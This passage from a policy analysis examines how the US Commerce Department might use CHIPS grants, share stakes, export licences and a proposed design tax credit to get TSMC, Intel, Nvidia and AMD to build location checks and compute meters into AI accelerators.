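Commerce and Intel took eight months to turn their preliminary terms of March 2024 into a final grant agreement. In August 2025, four days after a telephone call, officials obtained a tenth of the company, although the agreement did not mention such a stake.

The same pressure might have persuaded Intel to promise location checks, but getting them into products would have been harder. Intel's directors could issue shares by a vote, and Commerce had the first shares five days later. A new circuit takes years, so Intel could have agreed, assigned a small team and waited for the next election, since a new president might not care about the feature.

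Intel's need for money did not last that long. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026) reports that Tan called Lutnick in August 2026 before announcing a $15 billion stock sale. Lutnick approved the sale, but the government decided not to buy any shares. Intel ended up raising $23 billion, four times what Commerce had paid it a year earlier. A threat to withhold $5.7 billion would put much less pressure on a company that can raise that much, and Commerce has already paid that money.

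The call does suggest that officials keep some informal influence after a company's need has passed. This influence does not depend on shares, since Kasanmascheff notes that Nvidia also cited input from senior officials when it reinstated its chief executive in November 2026. But Intel gives up almost nothing by consulting an official, while a location check might drive away customers.

Commerce would be wise to put any promise it obtains from a company in a separate contract, with its own payment and its own basis in the statute. If it had put a location-check promise into the Intel share agreement, a ruling that the agreement was void could cancel the promise too. An informal promise avoids this risk because it has no legal force, but that also means Commerce could not enforce it. Congress could remove most of the legal doubt by authorising Commerce to require specified security features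 in return for an award, which would also give officials less need to threaten companies.

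## Can leverage over a factory reach the companies that design the chips?

TSMC has a CHIPS grant and makes accelerators for Nvidia and AMD. The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026) lists both companies as customers of TSMC's Arizona plants, along with Apple, Broadcom and Qualcomm. Commerce might not need an agreement with the designers if it could get TSMC to insist on a governance feature.

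A funded foundry could refuse designs that lack the feature, report how many chips it makes, write an identity key into each chip, offer designers a ready-made security block, or give compliant designs a lower price or an earlier place in the queue. How well these measures would work depends first on how much a foundry can learn about a chip another company designed.

### What a foundry can see

At tape-out, a foundry receives the layout of a chip that may have tens of billions of transistors, as a file of the geometric shapes in each layer. The software that checks the layout against the manufacturing rules can also search for a particular block if given its exact shape. Foundries already read tags in layout files to calculate royalties on licensed blocks. In one of the meter designs that Ansari reviews, the public key for checking licences is stored in mask ROM, a memory whose contents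 are part of the layout. TSMC could in principle read that key before making the masks and check that it was correct.

The layout does not contain the firmware, later updates or the server software. It may include a signing circuit that is connected to nothing, or one that the designer plans to disable with a fuse after manufacture. To rule this out, the foundry would have to work out what the circuits do from their shapes, which is a major reverse-engineering job on a chip of this size.

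Some contracts stop foundries from analysing a customer's design file, and it is hard to judge a chip's performance from the file anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, acknowledged both problems in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and it had no reason to exaggerate them.

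TSMC once manufactured a chip from its complete layout without knowing whose accelerator it would end up in. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found the TSMC-made die inside a Huawei accelerator, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC since 2020. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

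### Refusing designs without the feature

A flow-down condition requires a funded company to impose a duty on its customers or suppliers. TSMC would promise Commerce to manufacture an accelerator only if its design included, for example, a circuit that can sign replies to location pings. TSMC would have to agree to this condition, since Commerce cannot change a signed award alone. The chip designers would then have to accept new terms from TSMC, and some probably have supply agreements that run for years.

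Commerce would first have to define which tape-outs count. Export officials have struggled with a similar definition. From 2023 they told foundries to treat a chip as suspect if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. They later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit, and that a customer could order a die just below the threshold and have a packaging company build it into something more powerful.

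Accelerators with several dies make this check harder. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large dies in one package, and AMD's MI300 series stacks its computing dies on separate base dies. If the signing circuit is on one die and the computing is on another, TSMC could either refuse a good design because the computing die lacks the circuit or accept the designer's word that the circuit is on another die.

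Even if TSMC enforced the condition perfectly, Commerce might get little from Nvidia that it does not already have. Blackwell already has a key and signing functions. Commerce would still need firmware that answers location pings regardless of the owner's wishes and a promise to keep that firmware in place, and TSMC can provide neither. A meter would require new circuitry, but nobody has a finished design that TSMC could require.

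The easiest way for a designer to avoid conditions on a US factory is to have its chips made in Taiwan. When TSMC announced its larger Arizona plan in March 2025, Nvidia said it would "fully utilize TSMC's global manufacturing network", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA says TSMC's new fabs will be the 'foundational pillar'*. TSMC said the following month that about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would eventually be in Arizona, leaving about 70 per cent elsewhere. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5 and 20 per cent more than those from Taiwan, so an extra condition would be one more reason to order from Taiwan.

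TSMC cannot yet make the newest accelerators in Arizona. UA.News' *TSMC receives record $5.1bn in subsidies* (2026) reports that TSMC's first plant there makes 4-nanometre chips, and that 3-nanometre production should begin in the third quarter of 2027. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a 3-nanometre process, so a condition that applied only to chips made in Arizona would miss them until late 2027, even if Nvidia did nothing to avoid it.

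Commerce could ask TSMC to apply the condition in all its fabs. This would be much harder to avoid, because Nvidia would have to redesign its chips for Samsung or Intel, which takes years. It would also affect few products. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. But those chips bring in a large part of TSMC's revenue, and TSMC would have to enforce the condition worldwide in return for a grant towards some factories in Arizona. Taiwan's government would probably want a say in that decision.

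TSMC's strong position may not last, either. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing will stay concentrated enough for such controls to work for about as long as the more ambitious features take to develop. If Samsung or Intel became a good alternative by the time a meter was ready, TSMC could no longer make every chip designer include it.

### Counting chips and writing in their identities

A count of chips would be much easier to get. TSMC knows how many wafers it starts for each customer and how many dies pass their first electrical tests. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 65 800-square-millimetre dies, roughly the size of a large AI die. If 70 per cent of them work, 1,000 wafers give 45,500 good dies, enough for 22,750 accelerators with two dies each. If the designer could account for only 20,000, officials could ask about the other 2,750, though the packaging plant would have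 spoiled some of them.

A foundry's count of the chips it makes would make a location check more useful. A smuggled accelerator that never responds to a ping goes unnoticed unless someone knows it exists, and the foundry's count provides a check on the designer's own records. The count is not itself a governance feature, because it adds nothing to the chip and doesn't show where the chip goes.

TSMC could provide the figures without redesigning anything, though its customers treat their volumes as trade secrets. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, but a term in a grant contract might not count as a legal requirement because TSMC accepted it voluntarily. Commerce might therefore need the designers' consent. If the reporting requirement covered only the Arizona plants, a designer that disliked it could order from Taiwan instead.

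Chips would get their identity keys during packaging and testing. The machine that tests each chip runs the designer's test program and could also write a secret key into the chip's fuses. It would be safer for the chip to generate the secret key itself and give the factory only the matching public key, so that no one at the factory could copy the secret. The factory would keep a list of public keys and could sign a certificate for each chip it tested.

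This test shows more than the layout does, because a chip that answers a challenge correctly on the test machine has a working signing circuit. The test cannot show whether the firmware Nvidia ships six months later will still let an outsider use that circuit. The designer also has to provide the fuses and connect them to the signing circuit, or the circuit cannot read the key. Nvidia already puts its own keys into its chips, so the gain would be a second list of genuine chips, kept by someone other than Nvidia.

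A designer can avoid the condition by choosing where to package the chip, even if the wafer comes from Arizona. The first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, which Nvidia and TSMC presented in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. This should change. Han (2026), in *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*, reported that Taiwan had let TSMC put $20 billion into its Arizona subsidiary for a wafer fab and an advanced packaging plant, and GlobalFoundries' amended award also pays for packaging in the United States. But only the advanced packaging that accelerators need is scarce. Designers would still have plenty of choice for the simpler steps, because the bureau's 2025 list of approved packaging and test companies had 24 names, many of them Asian.

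### Making the feature cheap or profitable

A foundry gives its customers a design kit, a set of files that describe its transistors and the rules for using them. It also offers libraries of finished circuit blocks, such as memory, that it has tested on its manufacturing process. TSMC could use public money to add a signing block to its library or, one day, a meter. A designer that chose one of these blocks would save the work of adapting an open design to TSMC's process, and TSMC could tell from the block's tag that the layout included it.

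Designers could opt out of this arrangement by leaving the block out. The companies that matter most have the least need for it, because AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the Caliptra project together in 2022 and so have security designs of their own. A start-up with forty engineers might welcome a free one. The case is stronger for metering, which no designer has mastered. A tested meter in TSMC's library would remove part of the engineering cost and one good excuse for not including a meter.

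A price discount would be a weak incentive. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and TSMC takes 5 per cent off for compliant designs. That is $1,000 a wafer, or about $44 for each of the 22 or 23 accelerators. If the designer makes $20,000 profit on each accelerator, one lost sale in 450 would cancel the benefit. (These prices are round assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the result.)

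While capacity is short, an earlier place in the queue would be worth far more to a designer than a discount. On the same assumptions, an extra 1,000 wafers would bring the designer about $455 million in profit, while the discount on those wafers would be worth $1 million. Nvidia might well add a location check in exchange for the extra wafers. But TSMC would have to take them from another customer, perhaps Apple, which has no AI accelerators to put a check in and would object to losing wafers over one. TSMC could avoid this dispute by giving priority only among accelerator designs, or only in new capacity that the government had helped to build.

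Priority also gives the foundry a rough way to deal with firmware. TSMC could make a designer's place in the queue for one generation of chips depend on whether the feature still worked in the previous generation. TSMC would need someone else to test the chips in the field, but the designer would have a reason to keep the feature for as long as it wanted the next allocation. That incentive would last longer than one created by a single check at tape-out.

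Designers may have their own reason to cooperate. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks could lead governments not to extend export controls to more countries, which would leave companies with more customers. If that happened, those sales would be worth far more to designers than anything TSMC could offer.

### The rule that made foundries vet designers

The government has already used a regulation to make foundries act as gatekeepers. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it on 16 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, in response to customers who lied about what their chips could do. Foundries had to comply from the end of that month.

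The bureau stopped asking foundries to judge a chip's performance and instead asked them about things they could verify. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can find out from the packaging company roughly how many transistors the finished product has. Under the rule, officials presume that any advanced logic chip a foundry or packaging company wants to export is a controlled data-centre chip that needs a licence. The foundry can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that the chip's designer is trustworthy, or that the packaged chip has too few transistors to be a worry, with an approved packaging company vouching for the number.

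The rule recognises two kinds of trusted designer. "Approved" designers are on a list that government agencies vet. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Apple and Alphabet. "Authorized" designers are companies from Taiwan and various allied countries that have not yet been vetted this way. They must give the foundry information about themselves, including a completed know-your-customer form, and the foundry reports this information to the bureau every quarter, along with the products and quantities it sold them.

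A foundry already counts chips for the government, but it does not have to report on approved designers. Under this provision, the bureau gets quarterly figures on smaller firms but none on Nvidia or AMD. It reserved the power to require reporting on approved designers if they raised security concerns.

The rule is still in force and is stricter than when it began. Authorized designers were originally due to start losing their status in April 2026 unless they had applied for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026, after which applicants keep the status for only 180 days. The bureau expected about 20 more approved designers as a result. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told S&P Global that the extension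 preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries.

On 19 November 2026 the bureau tightened the rule. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized, and they have fewer ways to overcome the presumption. This immediately hurts Israeli designers, because Israel is not on the list for authorized status. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so the bureau may still change some details.

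None of this depended on subsidies. The bureau acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it regulate exports of items under US jurisdiction. Those items include many foreign-made chips because foundries make them with American technology. The rule binds TSMC in Taiwan as well as in Arizona. A foundry can refuse a grant, but to avoid the rule it would have to give up American equipment and software. Foundries also face penalties, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more over the chip that reached Huawei.

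The rule has much the same effect as a flow-down condition, since a designer outside the approved list must answer TSMC's questions satisfactorily to get its chips. But it applies to the designer's identity rather than the chip's design. The bureau could use it to get a governance feature by approving only designers that promise to include one, and TSMC would only have to check the list. This would have some precedent, because the agencies that vet designers already consider whether an applicant can guard against the "misuse and diversion of computing resources", though they have not required a chip feature so far.

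Officials can also use export licences to ask about foundries. Under a licence policy published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, companies that want to export certain AI chips must certify that American customers have enough supply and must address the effect on foundry capacity. Designers accept such terms because they want the licence.

### What would TSMC accept?

The Commerce Department finalized TSMC's award in November 2024. It was worth up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans, according to Patria.cz's *Klíčový výrobce čipů TSMC investuje 100 miliard dolarů do nové výroby*, citing Reuters. TSMC then planned to invest $65 billion in Arizona, so the grants would cover up to about 10 per cent of that investment.

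The plan has grown while the grant has stayed at $6.6 billion. The plan rose to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026, for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). On 4 December the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion during a visit by President Trump. Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, puts the potential total at $365 billion. The grant equals 2.5 per cent of the July plan and 1.8 per cent of the potential total.

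It is unclear how much of the grant Commerce has yet to pay. TSMC's finance chief said in January 2025 that the company had received the first $1.5 billion, which left $5.1 billion. UA.News, relaying the Taipei Times, reports that TSMC received $5.1 billion in subsidies in the first nine months of 2026, nearly all of it in the third quarter. That figure matches the unpaid balance, but it covers the United States, Japan, Germany and China together. The amount Commerce can still withhold is therefore between zero, if all of those subsidies were CHIPS money, and $5.1 billion, if TSMC has received no CHIPS money since January 2025.

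TSMC would accept a condition only if what it stood to gain, or to avoid losing, was greater than the cost:

*G* > *L* + *E* + *D*

*G* is the money that Commerce can still withhold, *L* is the profit on lost orders, *E* is the engineering cost and *D* is the cost of delay. TSMC does not name its customers in its revenue figures, so estimating *L* requires assumptions about how much each one buys. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was about $122 billion. If Nvidia provided a fifth of that and AMD a twentieth, their orders were together worth about $30 billion a year. If half of any lost revenue would have been profit, losing 1 per cent of these orders would reduce TSMC's profit by $150 million a year, or $750 million over five years.

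This estimate assumes that building and running the checks costs $200 million (*E*), and that the condition delays designs long enough to cost TSMC three months of profit in Arizona (*D*). UA.News reports that the Arizona subsidiary earned NT$54 billion, about $1.6 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, so three months of profit is roughly $500 million. *E* and *D* total about $700 million, and the rest of *G* is what TSMC could afford to lose in orders.

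The table shows the largest share of Nvidia's and AMD's business that TSMC could lose over the five years and still be better off accepting. In the last column, TSMC sells four-fifths of the freed capacity to other customers at the same profit.

| Money Commerce can withhold | Break-even loss, no resale | Break-even loss, four-fifths resold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | TSMC refuses | TSMC refuses |
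| $1 billion | 0.4% | 2% |
| $2.5 billion | 2.4% | 12% |
| $5.1 billion | 5.9% | 29% |
| $6.6 billion, the whole grant | 7.9% | 39% |

With demand so high now, the last column is probably more accurate, and a full $5.1 billion would give Commerce a fair bargaining position. But these two companies move orders in blocks larger than one per cent. On these figures Nvidia accounts for four-fifths of their combined business with TSMC, so if it moved a quarter of its orders to another foundry, TSMC would lose 20 per cent of that business. TSMC could accept that loss for $5.1 billion if it resold most of the capacity, but not for $2.5 billion.

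TSMC would presumably consult Nvidia before answering Commerce. If Nvidia had no objection, *L* would be close to zero, and any remainder above $0.7 billion would be enough. TSMC would also lose few orders if Samsung and Intel had to impose the same condition, since designers would have no better alternative. If the condition applied only in Arizona, TSMC would again lose few orders, because they would move to its fabs in Taiwan, but those chips would lack the feature. A single grant condition is therefore cheapest for TSMC when Nvidia is already willing to accept it or can avoid it.

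The grant is small compared with the other sums in TSMC's relationship with the government. At the current rate, the tax credit is worth $35 billion for every $100 billion of qualifying investment, and officials can't attach conditions to it. The December groundbreaking came less than four weeks before the credit's deadline for starting construction, which may have influenced the timing. A 25 per cent tariff on $20 billion of imported chips would come to $5 billion a year, about as much as the largest possible remainder of the grant. In its announcement of July's investment, the Commerce Department credits the January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan and quotes Wei as saying that the investment was to meet strong demand from American customers. Neither the department nor Wei gives the grant as the reason.

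Press reports also give some evidence of how TSMC weighs the grant against its independence. In August 2025, while Commerce was negotiating with Intel, Reuters reported that Lutnick was considering stakes in other grant recipients, including TSMC. The Wall Street Journal then reported that TSMC executives had held preliminary discussions about returning the subsidies if the government asked to become a shareholder. An official told the paper that the administration did not plan to seek shares from companies that were increasing their American investment.

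TSMC's reported threat to return the money is believable, even though those talks were preliminary, the sources were anonymous, and such a report could help TSMC in a negotiation. TSMC was then worth about $1 trillion, so $6.6 billion of its shares would have been well under 1 per cent of the company, and shares like Intel's would have given the government hardly any control. If TSMC was prepared to give up the money rather than accept even that, it would be unlikely to inspect its largest customers' designs for the same money. It would have more to lose by doing so, because customers choose TSMC partly on the understanding that it works only for them. Patria.cz reports that customers based in North America provided 70 per cent of TSMC's 2024 revenue.

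### Intel as a way to Nvidia

Intel has the government as a shareholder and Nvidia as a partner, so it seems to offer the government an easy way to reach a chip designer. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel shares at $23.28 each, or about 215 million shares, and it completed the purchase that December. If Nvidia still held them all in June 2026, it owned 4.3 per cent of Intel, compared with the 5.8 per cent that Commerce owned outright.

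That investment gives Nvidia some influence over Intel but gives Intel very little over Nvidia. Intel could threaten to withhold only the joint products, which it needs at least as much as Nvidia does. Nvidia has a financial interest in Intel's success, so it might prefer that Intel avoid a fight with its government shareholder. But the holding is small for a company of Nvidia's size, and Nvidia is unlikely to redesign an accelerator to protect it.

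The two companies agreed that Intel would build custom x86 processors (the type found in most servers) for Nvidia's AI systems in data centres, and personal computer chips that combine Intel's processors with Nvidia's graphics. The agreement did not commit Nvidia to making its accelerators in Intel's factories, so Intel would not receive their layouts and could not impose requirements on them at tape-out.

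Of the two, the data-centre processor is more interesting for governance because it would share a server with Nvidia's accelerators and run the software that controls them. Intel could build a location check into the processor, which could also collect signed reports from the accelerators and send them with its own. If a cloud company kept its servers intact, this would work about as well as a check in the accelerator.

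A smuggler could remove the accelerators and pair them with a different processor. To prevent that, Nvidia would have to make its accelerators run only with a processor that has the check, which would again be Nvidia's decision. Nvidia also designs its own server processors, Grace and Vera, and could sell more systems with those if it disliked what Intel had added. As the customer for the custom part, Nvidia would probably also have the final say on its specification.

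Intel's foundry business makes chips for other designers. Microsoft said in February 2024 that it would have a chip made on Intel's 18A process, without saying what the chip would do, and Amazon chose the same process that September for a networking chip in its AI systems. Both companies also design accelerators. If they moved those to Intel, a flow-down condition in an Intel agreement would reach two important designers, neither of which depends on foreign chip sales as Nvidia does. Cloud companies use most of their own accelerators in their own data centres, so they already know where the chips are and might not object much to a location check.

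Intel has reason to avoid driving away chip designers. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might pause or stop development of 14A, the process after 18A, if it could not find a significant outside customer. Intel is trying to win its first big orders from TSMC's customers, so it is badly placed to impose a condition that TSMC does not. If the condition drove away even one of them, it would damage the factory business that the government bought Intel shares to support.

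The design kit suits Intel better. Intel could take whatever security circuits it develops under the Secure Enclave programme, remove the secret parts, and offer them to every foundry customer as a tested block. Commerce could pay for that work. A cloud company that wanted to prove to clients that its chips were genuine might choose the block without being asked. Nvidia would first have to decide to have Intel manufacture an accelerator, and even then it could use its own block.

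## What hold does the government have on Nvidia and AMD directly?

Nvidia and AMD receive so little under the CHIPS Act that the government has almost nothing to take away from them. But they need its permission to export their best chips. In 2025 both agreed to give the government part of their China revenue to get that permission, even though it owned no shares in either company.

### What the designers receive

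Neither Nvidia nor AMD is among the 19 companies with a final CHIPS manufacturing award. AMD spun off its factories in 2009 into what became GlobalFoundries, which has a grant. They also don't receive the Section 48D tax credit, because it pays only for factories, as Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near* confirms. *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants the credit to expire, found that Intel, Texas Instruments, Wolfspeed and Applied Materials had reported 90 per cent of the $14.7 billion in credits that listed companies have disclosed. Nvidia gains indirectly when TSMC makes Blackwell wafers in Arizona, but TSMC claims the credit.

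Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The CHIPS Act's whole $39 billion manufacturing fund equals about 31 days of that revenue, or 54 days of that profit. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

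These comparisons slightly understate what a subsidy could do, because Nvidia would weigh the money against the cost of the condition, not against its whole revenue. Its data-centre sales are running at about $430 billion a year, and the company keeps about 75 per cent of revenue after production costs. If a governance feature lost it 1 per cent of those sales, its gross profit would fall by about $3.2 billion a year. A grant as large as TSMC's $6.6 billion would cover that for two years. If the feature lost it 5 per cent, the entire $39 billion would cover the loss for less than two and a half years. A subsidy could therefore pay for the engineering of a feature that customers didn't mind, but it could not make up for the lost sales if they objected.

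AMD would be cheaper to persuade, since $6.6 billion would be 19 per cent of its 2025 revenue of about $34.6 billion. But The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance* put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 90 per cent in July 2025. A deal with AMD alone would cover few AI chips, and any customer who disliked the feature could buy from Nvidia.

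### A tax credit for chip design

Chip designers tried to get more out of the CHIPS Act before it passed. In July 2022 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that some chip companies were considering whether to oppose the bill if the final text favoured manufacturers too heavily. It named AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm as companies that would gain little. The tax credit proposed in the House covered design as well as factories, while the Senate's covered only factories.

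The designers had a reasonable complaint about Intel. It competes with AMD in processors, and public money for its fabs would leave it more of its own cash for design. Manufacturers could answer that the United States already led the world in chip design and was short of factories, the problem Congress had set out to solve. Congress passed the version of the bill that subsidized manufacturing.

The main proposal since then is the Semiconductor Technology Advancement and Research (STAR) Act. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced the current version in January 2025. It would extend the Section 48D credit, which then stood at 25 per cent, and widen it to cover spending on chip design. In May 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association and 17 other trade groups asked Congress to adopt it, according to Tech Times' *Chip Industry Presses Congress to Extend the Tax Credit Anchoring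 $640 Billion* (2026). They pointed to government-backed design programmes in India and South Korea.

Mike Crapo, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, and Ron Wyden, its senior Democrat, said in August 2026 that they supported extending the manufacturing credit. The Cato Institute reports that industry groups also hope to have it expanded, perhaps in a year-end tax package. Congress had not passed a design credit by early December. If it passes one, the credit will be the first large subsidy that goes directly to the companies that decide what an accelerator contains.

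The sums would still be modest for Nvidia. Suppose it spends $20 billion a year on research and development, and half of that counts as chip design in the United States. At the current 35 per cent rate for factories, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion a year, about the profit on 1 per cent of its data-centre sales. If AMD spent $8 billion, the same assumptions would give it a credit of $1.4 billion, or 4 per cent of its 2025 revenue. Unlike a grant, the credit would be available every year, so a company that dropped the feature would lose the next year's money as well.

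Congress could make the credit depend on a governance feature, but tax officials can't judge whether an accelerator has a working signing circuit. NIST could certify each chip design at tape-out, much as the National Park Service certifies that the restoration of a historic building meets its standards before the Internal Revenue Service allows a tax credit for the work.

A designer spends most of the money before there is a chip to certify, so Congress would have to either pay the credit in advance and recover it if the finished product lacked the feature, or make the company wait. Congress would also need a way to recover the money if the designer later disabled the feature in firmware. The existing credit has a ten-year recapture rule for expansion in China, and a similar rule could apply here.

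The industry argues for the STAR Act on the grounds of foreign competition, and the companies the bill is meant to help might well stop supporting it if the credit required governance features in their chips. Designers can already claim the ordinary federal research credit, and since 2025 they have again been able to deduct the full cost of domestic research in the year they incur it. Neither benefit depends on what they design, so a conditional credit would have to offer enough additional money to make meeting the condition worthwhile.

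### Research money and government orders

The CHIPS Act also provided about $11 billion for research, some of it for design. The Biden administration chose Sunnyvale, California, for a national design facility to be run by Natcast, a non-profit created to operate the research programme. In August 2025 Commerce moved to take back $7.4 billion from Natcast, and Lutnick accused its founders of treating the money as a slush fund.

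Nvidia and AMD are not part of the shares-for-research deals that Commerce has announced since then. Those deals total $3.93 billion, about what Nvidia takes in every three days, so the company has little reason to give up shares and accept reporting duties for part of that sum.

An older programme gave the government much more influence over both companies. In 2017 the Energy Department's PathForward programme awarded AMD, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Cray and Hewlett Packard Enterprise a total of $258 million over three years to develop technology for the next generation of supercomputers. The companies had to pay at least 40 per cent of the total cost, bringing the programme's value to at least $430 million. They agreed to work on what the government wanted, including lower energy use and better reliability.

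PathForward worked on so little money partly because the Energy Department was about to buy the supercomputers and commercial customers also wanted chips that used less power. AMD went on to supply the processors for Frontier, the Oak Ridge National Laboratory supercomputer that became the fastest in the world in 2022. A federal buyer could likewise require attestation in its next order, and the designers might want it in their other products too. Metering would be harder to sell to other customers, so the government would probably have to pay most of its cost. The government's orders are also small compared with those of the big cloud companies, which bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in a single quarter.

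### Paying for permission to export

Export rules have already changed what Nvidia makes. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. When officials tightened the rule a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which had much less computing power than its best chips. The government did not pay for either redesign.

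Limiting an existing chip was probably much easier for Nvidia than adding a meter would be. The company also made the limited versions to keep selling to Chinese customers, who had no better legal choice. Even so, no subsidy or shareholding has yet produced a comparable change in an accelerator.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip and blocked its sale. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold inventory and purchase commitments. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, pressed his case with Trump in the Oval Office in July, and within days the company said the administration was changing course, The New York Times reported.

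Under terms set in August, Nvidia and AMD would get licences to sell Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in China and would pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Trump said he had first asked Huang for 20 per cent. In a filing later that month, Nvidia said it had not shipped any H20s under its licences, and the government had not issued a formal rule for the payments, according to Mukherjee (2025), in *Nvidia warns Trump's chip fee on China could trigger lawsuits, hit sales*.

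Nvidia had a strong financial reason to agree. It had left as much as $5 billion of possible China sales out of its forecast for a single quarter. If it made all of those sales, it would pay the government $750 million and keep $4.25 billion, not far short of Samsung's entire CHIPS grant. It had already written off some of the inventory, so much of the $4.25 billion would be profit.

In December 2025 Trump offered to let Nvidia sell the H200, a better chip than the H20, to approved customers in China if the government received 25 per cent, up from 15. The same terms would apply to AMD, according to Patria.cz's *Vítězství pro Nvidii*, which also reports that China had eventually rejected the H20. A few days before the offer, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had said her company was ready to pay the 15 per cent on the MI308.

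The administration instead chose to collect the 25 per cent through a tariff. Sofokleous10's *Nvidia* (2025) reported that, according to a Commerce official, the chips would travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security check, incur a tariff on arrival and then go on to China. On 14 January 2026 Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips passing through the country.

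The detour probably has a legal purpose. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee for handling a licence application. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the amount depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the port services the exporter used. A payment of 15 per cent of sales closely resembles that charge. The Constitution does allow tariffs on imports, although a court could still question whether a chip that lands only to be tested and sent abroad counts as an import.

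A company that has agreed to pay in return for a licence has little reason to challenge the payment, so any challenge is left to its shareholders. *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reported that two Nvidia stockholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026 for records of the agreements, alleging possible conflicts of interest and unlawful dealings with the White House and Commerce. Delaware law lets stockholders inspect a company's records if they have a proper purpose, and they often do so before deciding whether to sue the directors. The suit is therefore an earlier step than the one Intel's shareholder has taken. Nvidia had warned investors in August 2025 that a government request for a percentage of revenue "may subject us to litigation, increase our costs, and harm our competitive position".

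Nvidia's directors face a suit in California on another subject. It accuses them and the company's executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warnings about Huang's private life (Corso 2026, *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*).

A licence condition requiring a governance feature would be easier to defend legally than the payments. Requiring exported chips to answer location pings raises no money, so it is not a tax, and it serves the purpose of export control, which is to govern where chips go and who uses them. Officials routinely attach conditions to licences. In November 2025, Commerce required G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to meet security and reporting terms when it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips to each company. H200s bound for China already have to stop at an American laboratory,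 which could check that each chip answers a ping correctly before it leaves.

The administration asked for money instead. That may have been a missed opportunity, but Chinese buyers might have refused a chip that reported its location to an American server, which would have made the licence worthless to Nvidia.

The China licence has lost much of its value. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter without any sales of data-centre processors to China. Officials can't get much in return for access to a market that Nvidia has already left out of its plans. Licences for the Gulf and other growing markets probably now give them more leverage.

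### The president and Nvidia's board

After the Intel deal in August 2025, reporters asked whether the government would also take a stake in Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a stake was not under consideration at that time because he didn't think Nvidia needed financial support.

Price would have been an obstacle too. Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, so a 10 per cent stake would have cost over $400 billion. The whole $39 billion CHIPS manufacturing fund would have bought less than 1 per cent. The month before, Trump said he had once considered breaking up Nvidia to increase competition, but dropped the idea after learning that rivals would need years to catch up (Sims, *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*).

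In November 2026 Nvidia reinstated Huang after President Trump publicly urged it to. Huang had resigned on 12 November after news reports of extramarital relationships, including one with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and that the Justice Department is investigating for possible smuggling. US officials reportedly believed she had passed information to Beijing, which denies it. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Trump made his appeal on 20 November, and the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang three days later.

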